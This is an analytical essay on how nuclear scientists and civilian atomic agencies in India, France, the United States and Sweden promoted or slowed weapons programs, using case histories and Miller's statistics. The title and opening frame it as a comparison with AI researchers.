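# Scientists and civilian nuclear agencies as advocates of and brakes on weapons programs, and what their record suggests about AI researchers

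## What nuclear scientists control in a weapons decision

An atomic agency, such as Argentina's CNEA, France's CEA or India's Atomic Energy Commission, is a state body that runs a country's civilian nuclear research and power work. A government that wants nuclear weapons usually has to go through such an agency or build a rival to it, because the agency already employs the physicists, chemists and engineers and runs the plants. Some of these scientists have been advocates, whose actions made a weapons program more likely, faster or larger, while others have been brakes, who had the opposite effect, sometimes unintentionally. Political scientists disagree about how much difference either group made. A similar question arises today in artificial intelligence, where a few companies depend on scarce researchers, some of whom object to what their employers are building.

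### The two routes to fissile material

Fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium) is the hardest ingredient of a nuclear weapon to obtain. The industrial processes that produce it also serve power stations.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, from about 0.7% in natural uranium. Plant operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 towards the walls. The operators collect the lighter gas from the middle and repeat the process. Most commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, according to *What is Uranium?* (2023), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is commonly above 90%. A country can rearrange the same centrifuges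 to make either reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains in *Uranium Enrichment* (2021).

A country that makes its own reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. Enriching the uranium to 5% means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Going from 5% to 20% means removing another 105, and going from 20% to 90% only about 27 more. Effort isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but published estimates follow the same pattern. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), estimates that reaching 5% takes about 70% of the effort needed to reach 90%, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that reaching 20% takes about 90% of it.

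The other route is reprocessing, which chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Any working reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes in *Fissile Materials Basics*. Governments give civilian reasons for reprocessing, chiefly to reduce waste and reuse the plutonium as fuel. Those reasons can be sincere or a cover for weapons work. India justified a reprocessing plant by its plans for breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume, and then used the plant for weapons, according to the Center's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

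Nuclear energy and weapons programs overlap in their people as much as in their plants. An energy program trains specialists in nuclear physics and engineering whose skills a weapons program also needs. A 1946 US government report, which Nicholas Miller quotes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), described nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as the same industry and the same technology.

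A country with trained staff and an enrichment or reprocessing plant therefore has much of what it needs for a weapons option, meaning that it could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not decided to. Miller cites a count of 21 countries that developed such plants and never acquired weapons. The time needed to build a weapon depends on how long it takes to produce the material and how long it takes to develop the rest of the weapon. According to estimates collected in Niv Farago's *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* (2025), US officials thought in 2023 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in one to two weeks, but would need several months to a year to master the rest. A weapons option can accumulate without a cabinet vote, through engineering choices that the agency defends one by one as civilian.

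### Who takes part, and what the scientists hold

A political leader normally makes the final decision, while the atomic agency, the armed forces, research institutes, the legislature and the public become involved at different stages. In South Africa, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research on nuclear explosives in 1971 on the authority of the minister of mines alone. South African scientists later described the aim as peaceful nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which need the same kind of device as a weapon test. The scientists secretly tested a scale model without nuclear material in May 1974, and the prime minister approved a small number of devices only after that test. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to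 deliver. The military's engineering organization, Armscor, took over in 1978 and had it redesigned. President F. W. de Klerk explained the program to parliament in 1993, when the weapons no longer existed.

In South Africa, the scientists were involved first and the leader second, while the soldiers came in late and the legislature last. Other countries have followed other sequences. Ukraine's parliament, for example, voted in 1994 to give up the arsenal the country had inherited from the Soviet Union. But the South African case shows how much can happen before anyone with formal authority over war and peace considers the matter.

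Nuclear scientists seldom have the authority to decide whether to build weapons. But they control technical information, choose which facilities to build, can give or withhold their labour, and have credibility with the public.

A leader who wants to know how much a bomb would cost or how long it would take has to ask the people who would build it, and they may care a good deal whether the program goes ahead. They can help it win approval by giving a low estimate or stop it by giving a high one. The leader could ask for a second opinion, but a small country may have only one group of people competent to give an estimate.

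Choices about facilities take longer to affect a weapons decision. If an agency picks the common light-water reactor, the country depends on foreign suppliers for enriched fuel unless it also builds an enrichment plant. A reactor that runs on natural uranium avoids that dependence. These choices look like economic ones when engineers make them, but ten or fifteen years later they determine whether a leader with different ideas has a plant to use for weapons.

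Labour matters because a program needs scientists who are present and willing to work. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, forced deep cuts on the country's atomic agency, and many nuclear scientists went abroad. Farago recounts that by 1985 the government wanted them back, so it appealed to them to return and started a doctoral program to train replacements. Such efforts can repair a shortage, but they take years. Programs that have scientists can still fail, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans blames the failure of many programs on how governments managed the scientists they had.

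Unlike the other three, credibility is something scientists can keep when they leave. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a bomb would be cheap or a plant is purely peaceful, so they give a respected physicist's word on such questions more weight than a politician's. A scientist who resigns loses access to new information and any say over facilities, but may be more widely believed than before.

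### Three explanations of why states build the bomb

How much influence scientists gain from controlling these four things depends on what drives weapons decisions. Sagan distinguishes three explanations, which he calls models "in the very informal sense of the term".

In the security model, states have no higher authority to protect them, so a state whose rival gets nuclear weapons must either build its own or rely on an ally's. Each new arsenal then frightens another neighbour, and states show restraint when threats fade. In this view, the threat largely determines the decision, and scientists carry it out.

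The domestic politics model gives scientists a much larger part. Three groups recur in Sagan's reading of the case histories: the nuclear establishment, meaning officials in state laboratories and reactor facilities; units of the armed forces; and politicians whose party or voters want the bomb. He borrows the mechanism from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons. In this account, the idea for a weapon starts in a state laboratory, where scientists like it because it is technically exciting and keeps money and prestige coming. They find a military sponsor, or create one. Together they win over ministers and legislators by shaping their beliefs about costs, benefits and foreign dangers. The coalition wants the program first, then uses a foreign threat to justify it. Sagan thinks India is the case that fits this model best.

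In the norms model, leaders build or renounce nuclear weapons because of what the act signals about their country. Sagan compares the bomb to a national airline, which some poor states run at a loss because modern states have one. In 1950s France, the bomb signaled great-power status. By the 1990s, most states had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a new nuclear state would be associated with Iraq and North Korea, an association Ukraine had reason to avoid.

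Sagan thinks the domestic politics model, like the others, explains some cases well and others badly. He concedes that nobody has a developed theory of when pro-bomb coalitions form or prevail. This gap is serious because no case could disprove the domestic model if analysts judge a coalition's strength by whether it got its way. Sagan makes much the same complaint about the security model, whose users often start from a decision and work backwards to a threat that "must" have caused it.

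Defenders of the security model reply that domestic struggles and norms are real but follow security conditions. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to acquire nuclear weapons. It must face a grave threat against which no ally offers reliable protection, and it must have the chance to complete a weapon. In their book *Nuclear Politics*, which covers sixteen countries, they argue that safe or protected states do not want the bomb and weak, unprotected ones cannot get it. On this account, lobbying by physicists would have little effect on whether a state wants the bomb or can get it.

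Farago reexamines Sagan's cases and adds others. His strongest case is Iran. Khomeini regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam and froze the reactor contracts he had inherited. Iran resumed its nuclear work in 1984, although its leader and his creed had not changed. The threat had grown by then, because Iran was four years into a war with Iraq, and foreign governments kept helping Iraq despite its use of chemical weapons.

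The reply is weaker in other cases. South Africa destroyed its weapons as white rule was ending, and Sagan infers that de Klerk feared who would inherit them. Farago counts this as a security motive too, but if security includes fear of one's own successors, it is hard to think of a decision it would exclude. On Argentina, Farago argues that defeat in the Falklands War helped to bring down the military government, and that the resulting improvement in foreign relations made it easier to renounce weapons. That may well be right, but much of the explanation depends on the change of government. He also grants that domestic battles help to explain why India did not test until ten years after China, which is a long delay. The reply is fairly convincing on whether a government becomes interested in the bomb at all, but it leaves scientists a good deal of influence over how soon the country gets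 the bomb, by which route and in what numbers.

### What the statistics show about civilian programs

If nuclear establishments generally pushed for weapons, and did so effectively, countries with civilian programs should have sought weapons more often than others. Sagan's 2011 review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, found no robust knowledge about whether they had, and Miller then tried to find out.

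Miller's main dataset has one entry for each country in each year from 1954, when the first power reactor came online, to 2000. A country has an energy program if it has a power reactor operating or, on a wider definition, under construction. It "pursues" weapons once it takes important steps towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision. Miller takes the coding of pursuit from another scholar. He compares countries with and without energy programs, controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, and runs separate comparisons for the later stages.

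| Miller's comparison | With energy program | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting to pursue weapons (reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Same (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Pursuers that acquired weapons | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the weapons program | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

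The chance of pursuit more than doubles in the second row, which seems to count against Miller's argument. But the gap depends heavily on Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons program began, and it shrinks after controlling for industry and income. With those controls, an energy program is associated with 40% higher odds of pursuit, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect, while industrial capacity multiplies the odds about sevenfold. The estimated effect of an energy program is negative in seven of his nine main models. Twenty-eight countries had energy programs and never pursued weapons. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began to pursue them, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Miller acknowledges that because weapons programs are rare, his analysis could miss a modest effect in either direction.

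He accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political mechanisms push the other way. One is detection. Energy programs buy from foreign firms, offer spies visible targets and usually come with safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. This is why the table shows a low rate of underestimates. American analysts overestimated these programs far more often, however, so their assessments were more alarmed but not clearly more accurate, and alarm is enough to bring pressure.

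The other mechanism is that sanctions do more harm to a country with a nuclear energy program. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations and only twelve made fuel rods for the common light-water type, so a supplier could threaten a country's electricity. In 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials who met to discuss American demands about their nuclear work said Taiwan had to accept them, because the United States controlled the fuel for plants that would soon supply half the island's power. The same dependence can lead a nuclear establishment to oppose weapons out of self-interest. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering weapons because they feared what it would do to their reprocessing plans. The mechanism fails when nobody imposes serious penalties, and France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons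 with energy programs under way.

Miller's result needs careful interpretation as evidence about scientists' influence, because he counts power reactors and deliberately leaves out research reactors. An atomic agency with a research reactor and an enrichment laboratory, but no power station, therefore counts as no program. An average near zero could also result if scientists were strong advocates in some countries and strong brakes in others. Only the histories of particular countries can show whether scientists had little influence or had opposing effects that cancelled out.

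### Testing whether the scientists mattered

Scientists influenced a weapons decision if the outcome would have differed had they acted otherwise while the leader, the threat and the foreign pressure stayed the same. The fact that a country built a bomb after its scientists lobbied for one, or stopped after they protested, doesn't establish that influence. "Outcome" here includes the date, size and route of a program as well as whether it produced a weapon. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened, as Sagan says of his own speculation about Ukraine, but records of what leaders knew and intended can make one answer much more likely than another.

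In a hypothetical country whose rival has just tested a nuclear weapon, the president leans towards building a bomb and asks the director of the atomic agency how long it would take. The director privately opposes the idea and thinks it would take six years, but says fifteen, and the cabinet drops the plan.

The director's effect on the decision depends on what would have happened if the estimate had been six years and everything else had stayed the same. If the cabinet minutes show that ministers were ready to approve anything under ten years, and no other laboratory in the country could have checked the figure, the program would probably have gone ahead, so the director was a brake. If the minutes show that ministers had given up a week earlier because the foreign supplier of their reactor fuel had threatened to cut it off, the false estimate changed nothing. In that case, the agency's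 engineers may have been the brake without knowing it, if they chose a reactor that needed imported fuel over a workable alternative. If the defence ministry employed physicists who would have caught the error within two years, the director delayed the program by up to two years.

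## How atomic agencies promoted weapons in India, France and the United States

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's atomic agency and ran it until 1966, understated the difficulty of building a bomb. In October 1964 he announced that India could make one within eighteen months, and he soon added that bombs were cheap. He spoke with some authority because his staff had spent years building the agency's plants.

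Atomic agencies in India and France promoted weapons in roughly the same sequence, with different results. Each agency built plants that could serve either power stations or weapons. Its leaders told ministers that a weapon could be built soon and cheaply, and they found politicians who wanted one. By the time a prime minister had to decide, the agency could present the decision as partly made. The American weapons laboratories already had a weapons program, so their leaders instead used their control over technical information to oppose a treaty that would have ended nuclear tests.

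### Bhabha's plants and prices

The Indian agency ran CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor, at Trombay, outside Bombay. In the early 1960s the agency's engineers built a plant there to reprocess the reactor's fuel, officially to supply breeder reactors. In *Ploughshares and Swords*, a history of the Indian program based on archives in several countries, Sarkar (2022) notes that Canada's safeguards on the reactor were too weak to prevent the reprocessing. She also thinks the agency's distance from New Delhi, nearly 900 miles, helped it avoid political interference and parliamentary oversight.

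Bhabha was careful at first. In April 1964 he wrote to Lal Bahadur Shastri, then the minister handling atomic energy, about a press report that India could make a bomb. His *Note, Homi Bhabha to Shri Lal Bahadur Shastri* (1964) said that officials had long stated openly that India could do so if it wanted to, but denied that the agency was seeking a decision to go ahead. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister who had backed Bhabha for two decades and opposed nuclear weapons, died the next month, and Shastri succeeded him. Bhabha made his eighteen-month claim on 4 October. As Abraham and Ramana point out, that was nearly two weeks before China's first nuclear test, although Indian leaders already expected it.

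China exploded its device on 16 October. Eight days later, in a radio address for United Nations Day, Bhabha argued that a country with enough nuclear weapons could deter another from using them. He also quoted prices, and Sarkar reports several of them, along with a figure from a panel the British government set up to study India's intentions.

| Who gave the figure | What it covered | US dollars |
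|---|---|---|
| Bhabha on the radio, October 1964 | 50 atomic bombs | under 21 million |
| Bhabha in the same broadcast | 50 two-megaton hydrogen bombs | about 31 million |
| Bhabha, from an American report | One two-megaton explosion | 600,000 |
| Bhabha to an American scientist, January 1965 | Making and testing one crude device | about 10 million |
| British panel, 1966 | One test | about 2.8 million |

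The American report came from Project Plowshare, a program that studied peaceful nuclear explosions. US officials had presented it at a UN conference in Geneva that September. At $600,000 each, fifty devices would cost $30 million, almost exactly what Bhabha told his listeners fifty hydrogen bombs would cost. He seems to have taken the price of one more device in a country that already had the factories, designs and test sites, and applied it to India, which had never built even a simple atomic bomb.

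Sagan notes that Bhabha's cost estimate for fifty atomic bombs left out the reactors, the separation plants and the cost of taking scientists away from development projects. It also left out any means of getting the bombs to China. India had far too little plutonium for fifty bombs. K. A. Nambiar, a Communist member of parliament who had visited Trombay, told his colleagues that India was producing a few kilograms, enough for two bombs of the smallest type.

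In private Bhabha was more realistic. In January 1965 he mentioned a cost of $10 million for a single device, about half his public price for fifty. The British panel thought a single test would cost even less, because India had already paid for the reactor and the reprocessing plant. A first explosion was cheap for India by then, but Bhabha's broadcast presented the price of explosions as if it were the price of deterrence. A force that could deter China would have been expensive, and the panel doubted that India could soon afford long-range bombers or missiles.

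### What Shastri conceded

Shastri opposed a bomb on moral grounds and because he thought India too poor to build one, but support for his position was weakening. At a Congress party meeting in early November 1964, most speakers on foreign policy wanted India to make atomic bombs, though the meeting then adopted a resolution that science should serve only peaceful development. On 27 November, the right-wing Jana Sangh party proposed a motion in parliament to manufacture nuclear weapons.

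Members who supported the motion cited Bhabha's cost estimates to counter Shastri's argument about poverty. Shastri replied that the estimates were based on American costs that did not apply to India. Two members, one Communist and one on the centre-right, asked him to ensure that Bhabha and other scientists took such views to the government before taking them to the press.

The government defeated the motion, but Shastri gave some ground. He told parliament that Bhabha wanted to develop nuclear devices as far as possible for peaceful purposes, and he did not say whether such work had begun. He had also agreed to a classified project that, according to Sagan, aimed to have a peaceful nuclear explosion ready within six months of a political decision, although newspapers reported the day after his speech that he had held firm against the bomb. Raja Ramanna, the Trombay physicist who directed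 the project, later wrote that persuading Shastri must have been very hard because he opposed atomic explosions of any kind.

The compromise suited both sides. The US Central Intelligence Agency observed at the time that opponents of a bomb could say India's policy had not changed, while supporters could feel they weren't losing a year of weapons development. It suited Bhabha especially well because his agency could do most of the work on a bomb under the name of a peaceful explosion, without the decision that Shastri had refused to make.

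It's hard to separate Bhabha's effect on opinion from that of China's nuclear test. The commandant of India's National Defence College told an Australian diplomat that the day after the test, 25% of its students and staff favoured a bomb and 75% opposed one. About four weeks later the proportions had reversed, according to the diplomat's report, *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* (1964). News of the test alone had therefore not persuaded most of them. Bhabha's broadcast came in that interval, but so did the Congress party's debate and weeks of argument in the press. The commandant himself still thought the cost and complexity of delivery was the best argument against a bomb.

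### Sarabhai's opposition and Ramanna's group

Shastri and Bhabha died within two weeks of each other in January 1966. Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister. In May her government put Vikram Sarabhai, a physicist who led India's space research, in charge of the atomic agency. In *Unfriendly guardians*, Ji (2021) found from the papers of the prime minister's office that Sarabhai had been the favourite from the start.

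Sarabhai thought a bomb was a poor use of India's money. Within a week of his appointment, he told reporters that a bomb without a defence system behind it was a "paper tiger". Ramanna remembered him mocking Bhabha's cost estimates by saying that anyone could ask the price of two yards of cloth, but nobody could make two yards without a loom or a mill.

Historians disagree about what Sarabhai did next. Sagan writes that he ordered a halt to preparations for a peaceful explosion. Sarkar finds that he neither encouraged the work nor ended it, and that the group at Trombay carried on quietly. Its members included Ramanna, the chemical engineer Homi Sethna, and the physicists P. K. Iyengar and R. Chidambaram. They also had reason to resent their new chief over funding. According to participants in a discussion summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2021), they wanted more money than he would give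 them.

The group made progress by building another machine with both civilian and military uses. In late 1968 Sarabhai approved PURNIMA, a small experimental plutonium reactor based on a Soviet design. He wanted it as a step towards breeder reactors, but scientists could also use it to measure two things a bomb designer needs to know: how long a neutron survives before plutonium absorbs it, and how well different materials reflect neutrons back into the fuel. Sarkar writes that the scientists arranged informal funding to keep the reactor out of the agency's official budget. This avoided questions from the government's Planning Commission and foreign spies, and possibly from Sarabhai himself.

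His opposition had limits. In January 1967 he told the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that the NPT, then under negotiation, should not stop countries from developing peaceful nuclear explosions. In September 1971 he told a conference in Vienna that his agency was working on the engineering for them. He was a weaker brake than his reputation suggests, partly because he wanted to keep India's choices open and partly because his subordinates ran the laboratories.

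Sarabhai may still have delayed the advocates by several years. In 1965, US intelligence agencies thought India would be able to test within one to three years, but it did not test until 1974. Some of that delay was technical, however. The PURNIMA reactor did not start up until 1972, and breakdowns at the reprocessing plant then left so little plutonium that the scientists shut the reactor down to save what they had.

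Sarabhai died suddenly on 30 December 1971. Sethna took over the agency and Ramanna became director at Trombay, so two members of the explosions group held the posts that would have let Sarabhai stop them. They lobbied Gandhi and recruited two defence laboratories, one to work on the explosives that would surround the plutonium and the other on detonators. Gandhi probably approved the project in the autumn of 1972, though historians have found no document recording her decision.

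India exploded its device on 18 May 1974. Only Gandhi, a few personal advisers and scientists from the agency took part in the decision. According to Sagan, the defence minister learned of the plan ten days beforehand and the foreign minister 48 hours beforehand. Nobody asked the armed forces how a nuclear weapon would fit their plans. At the last secret meetings in early 1974, Gandhi asked the scientists no questions and gave no reasons for agreeing.

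### Whether the agency or China explains the explosion

Sagan argues that the Chinese threat is a poor explanation for India's 1974 test. If India had urgently needed an answer to China's bomb, it could have started a crash program and tested by the later 1960s, or consistently sought a nuclear power's promise of protection, but it did neither. It tested less than three years after a war in which it defeated and weakened Pakistan, one of its rivals. Sagan also notes that Gandhi's government was very unpopular in early 1974, and that her support rose by a third in the month after the explosion.

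Sarkar's research weakens the last part of this argument. If Gandhi approved the device in 1972, she did so at the height of her power, after winning the war and a round of elections. Her troubles in 1974 might explain why she gave the final order to explode it that spring, but they can't explain why it was built.

Sarkar also describes how the threat to India had changed since 1964. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, assured India that the United States would take a grave view of any Chinese move against it. Ten days later, after a secret trip to Beijing, he told India's ambassador to expect no American help if China intervened in a war between India and Pakistan. When that war came in December, the United States sent a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal. India won, but its leaders now saw China and the United States as acting together on Pakistan's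 side.

Gandhi had also been interested in nuclear weapons before Sethna and Ramanna took over, so the scientists did not talk a reluctant prime minister into a bomb. In November 1970, the head of India's defence research organization asked his staff to propose a long-range missile within four years because she wanted one. When her cabinet refused in June 1972 to pay for a missile to carry nuclear warheads, she funded it from money under her own control.

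Even so, India handled the explosion oddly for a country responding to China. The government had no missile ready, did not ask the services about targets, and had no systematic program of weapons or further tests to follow. The army gained nothing it could use from the experiment, which the agency's scientists had wanted for ten years.

Both causes were probably necessary. Shastri would have faced much less pressure in November 1964 without China's test, and might never have agreed to the explosions project. Without Bhabha's reactor and reprocessing plant, and the work of Ramanna's group under Sarabhai, Gandhi would have had nothing to approve in 1972 and might have waited most of a decade for a device. The agency strongly influenced when India exploded a device and why it called the explosion peaceful, but it had less influence over whether India wanted a nuclear option at all.

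### How the French agency planned for plutonium

General de Gaulle created France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, in 1945 and gave it responsibilities in science, industry and defence. Its first scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist who opposed military work, and the government dismissed him in April 1950. Early in 1951, the government reorganized the agency and gave most of the power to the general administrator, an official rather than a scientist. Pierre Guillaumat took the post that year and pursued energy and defence aims together, as Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* recounts.

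France had more than twenty governments between 1946 and 1958, and few ministers stayed long enough to master the subject. Gabrielle Hecht's *Political Designs*, a history of the French reactors, finds that the CEA's leaders entirely controlled the nuclear program in the early 1950s. In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan presented by Félix Gaillard, the junior minister responsible. From 1953 the CEA built three reactors at Marcoule in southern France and a plant to extract their plutonium.

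These reactors ran on natural uranium, so they needed no foreign fuel. They supplied some electricity from the start, in partnership with the national power company, and they made plutonium, which engineers then expected to need for breeder reactors. The civilian case was therefore credible, and many who made it probably believed it. The CEA kept the military purpose confidential until 1958, according to Reflets de la physique (2018).

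Guillaumat also had to keep treaties from ruling out a French bomb. The plan for a European army, the European Defence Community, included a limit of 500 grams of plutonium a year, too little for a bomb program. The first Marcoule reactor alone could produce about 10 kilograms. A later plan for a European atomic energy community would have required the other members to agree to any French bomb. Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956*, an admiring account on a military history site, gives Guillaumat much of the credit for defeating both limits. That is probably too generous, since the French parliament rejected the European army in 1954 largely because deputies objected to German rearmament and to losing control of French troops.

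Late in 1954, soon after that vote, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France set up a secret defence branch inside the CEA under the uninformative name Bureau of General Studies. The armed forces had wanted the work, but successive governments thought the military lacked the staff, money and unity to do it. The first Marcoule reactor started up in 1956. In April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed an order to prepare a test for early 1960. De Gaulle returned to power weeks later and kept to the schedule, and France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

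Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965) is the classic study of these years. In Scheinman's account, a small group of officials, politicians and military officers centred on the CEA directed atomic policy, while cabinets and parliament mostly stood aside. On this view, Gaillard was approving a weapons program in 1958 that already existed.

Later historians have changed this picture. Hecht shows that engineers and managers designed their reactors to suit a particular idea of what the French state should be, and that the finished reactors then shaped nuclear policy. The CEA's influence therefore went deeper than lobbying, because a minister who accepted a reactor design also accepted much of the policy tied to it.

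Others give elected leaders a larger part than Scheinman did. According to the CEA's history of its own military division (2025), Mendès France launched the decision process in 1954. The CEA has an obvious interest in showing that a prime minister authorized its weapons work, but Mendès France did create the secret branch, and later governments took further steps before the order of 1958. French leaders decided in small, secret stages, and each stage left less to decide in the next.

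The CEA most clearly affected how soon France got the bomb. If the agency had spent the early 1950s on research alone, Gaillard could have signed the same order in 1958 and then waited years for the plutonium. It is harder to argue that France would otherwise never have built a bomb. Soviet threats and a lack of American support during the Suez crisis of 1956 had persuaded many French politicians that they could not rely on an ally, and de Gaulle wanted a French bomb for reasons that had little to do with the CEA.

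### How the American laboratories fought a test ban

The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons by the end of the 1950s, so its weapons scientists were defending a program rather than trying to start one. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, designed every American nuclear warhead. A treaty banning all nuclear tests would have ended much of their work.

In 1957, President Eisenhower was considering a pause in nuclear testing. Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist whose laboratory had founded Livermore, told him that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret and that more tests would produce "clean" bombs, without radioactive fallout, within seven years. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who had worked at Livermore for 26 years and supported a test ban, described the meeting in *Physics Today*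 and observed that the United States still had no clean bombs by 1983 (DeWitt 1983).

Teller and Lawrence did not get their way immediately. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to suspend tests, and the United States stopped testing that autumn for nearly three years. By mid-1959 Livermore's managers were complaining that the moratorium was holding back new designs. Officials inside the nuclear establishment had also disagreed with Teller and Lawrence. In 1957 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, publicly called for an end to tests of the largest hydrogen bombs, as Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* records.

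The laboratories had more effect on the treaty that followed. Their studies suggested that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that a 300-kiloton bomb might register on distant instruments as one kiloton. This made a ban on underground tests seem almost impossible to enforce. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under President Kennedy and wanted a complete ban, later wrote a history of the negotiations that repeatedly describes the laboratories' resistance. The treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left the laboratories free to continue testing underground.

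President Carter took office in 1977 determined to conclude a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty. In the summer of 1978, when the treaty seemed close, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger took the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, to see Carter. They argued against the treaty, and DeWitt writes that progress stopped after the visit. Agnew later said there was "no question" that they had influenced Carter with facts.

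By then the main argument in Washington had shifted from detecting Soviet cheating to keeping American weapons reliable. The laboratories said that without testing, nobody could be sure ageing warheads would still work. This shift gave them an advantage, because a president had almost nobody to ask about reliability except the people who designed the warheads. University seismologists, by contrast, could check claims about hidden explosions, and their methods kept improving. By 1983 the Livermore official in charge of verification was arguing that a cavity could hide a ten-kiloton explosion, down from the earlier figure of 300.

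DeWitt thought the laboratories had created this problem themselves, because they never expected testing to stop and so never tried to design warheads that factories could reliably reproduce without tests. He also attributed their opposition to institutional self-interest. Livermore alone employed more than 7,000 people, and a general who oversaw weapons work had told Congress that the whole establishment was like a corporation and needed more underground tests.

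Agnew and DeWitt were on opposite sides, but both said the directors had changed Carter's mind. Both had reasons to say so, since Agnew was claiming a success and DeWitt was blaming an opponent. Other evidence suggests the laboratories were less decisive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had told the defence secretary in March 1977 that a complete ban was not in the national interest, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980). Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists several causes of Carter's "cold feet", including doubts that the Senate would ratify a treaty, worries about the stockpile, disagreement among scientists and vigorous lobbying.

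A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a president has good reason to hesitate if he expects the military and the weapons laboratories to testify against it, even if they haven't persuaded him. If Agnew and Batzel had supported the ban, Carter would still have faced opposition from the Joint Chiefs, but he could have answered the reliability argument by citing the two men best placed to judge it. Their opposition probably made a difficult treaty much harder to get. Carter left office without a treaty, and President Reagan ended the negotiations in 1982.

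### Where advocacy was not enough

The advocates in all three countries made technical forecasts that the people they advised could not easily check. Bhabha's forecast of eighteen months and Teller's of seven years came from men who would do the work if it was approved. Neither man suffered much for being wrong, because his forecast had served its purpose long before anyone could test it.

The advocates also needed a politician who had his own reasons to agree. Guillaumat had Gaillard, who presented the plutonium plan as a junior minister and ordered the test as prime minister, and Ramanna had Gandhi. Agnew and Batzel reached Carter through a member of his cabinet when he was already worried about the Senate. When a leader disagreed and was willing to say so, the advocates got less. Bhabha was famous, most speakers at the ruling party's meeting were on his side, and China's new bomb was frightening,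 but Shastri still gave him only a study. Eisenhower listened to Teller and Lawrence but then stopped nuclear testing.

The American laboratories had an easier task than the Indian or French agencies because they only had to prevent a change, which they could do by raising enough doubt. Bhabha and Guillaumat needed money to build plants and, eventually, an order to use them for weapons. Having a civilian purpose helped them get the money, since ministers could approve a reactor without approving a bomb, but it could not get them the order.

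India's scientists proved in 1974 that their nuclear device worked, and most of the public was delighted. Indira Gandhi remained in power for almost three more years, but neither she nor the prime ministers who followed her ordered another explosion until 1998.

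## How Swedish defense researchers built a weapons option that was never used

In July 1958 FOA, Sweden's defence research institute, drew up two research programs because parliament had yet to decide on nuclear weapons. The device program, intended for a yes, would prepare the design of a Swedish bomb and required 395 people and about 120 million kronor. The protection program, intended for a no, would study how to survive other countries' bombs and required 283 people and about 100 million kronor. Parliament approved the protection program and postponed its decision on the bomb.

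The protection program would cost five-sixths as much as the device program, which suggests how much the two overlapped. In *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001), the historian Thomas Jonter used FOA's declassified files to show that its researchers kept studying how Sweden could make plutonium for weapons and what it would cost. Unlike Bhabha and Guillaumat, who had needed a politician who would eventually approve weapons, FOA's scientists worked for politicians who mostly wanted to avoid deciding, and for about eight years their research made that possible.

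### What FOA and the company wanted from each other

Sweden's defense research institute, FOA, opened in April 1945. Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander of the armed forces asked it what was known about the new weapon. Within a year, 54 researchers were working on the subject, half of them outside the institute. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, FOA's head of chemistry, suggested that Sweden build reactors for energy and treat the plutonium as a by-product. This reversed the American approach, which was to build reactors to make plutonium for bombs, with civilian energy as a by-product.

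AB Atomenergi, founded in 1947, was given the job of building those reactors. The state owned four-sevenths of the company, and 24 private companies, mostly in energy, mining, steel and engineering, owned the rest. AB Atomenergi began working with FOA in 1948, and the two signed a formal agreement in December 1949. The company would supply uranium, fuel, reactors and a reprocessing plant. FOA would turn the plutonium into metal, design the weapon and study its effects. In a serious military situation, the company would put its resources at FOA's disposal.

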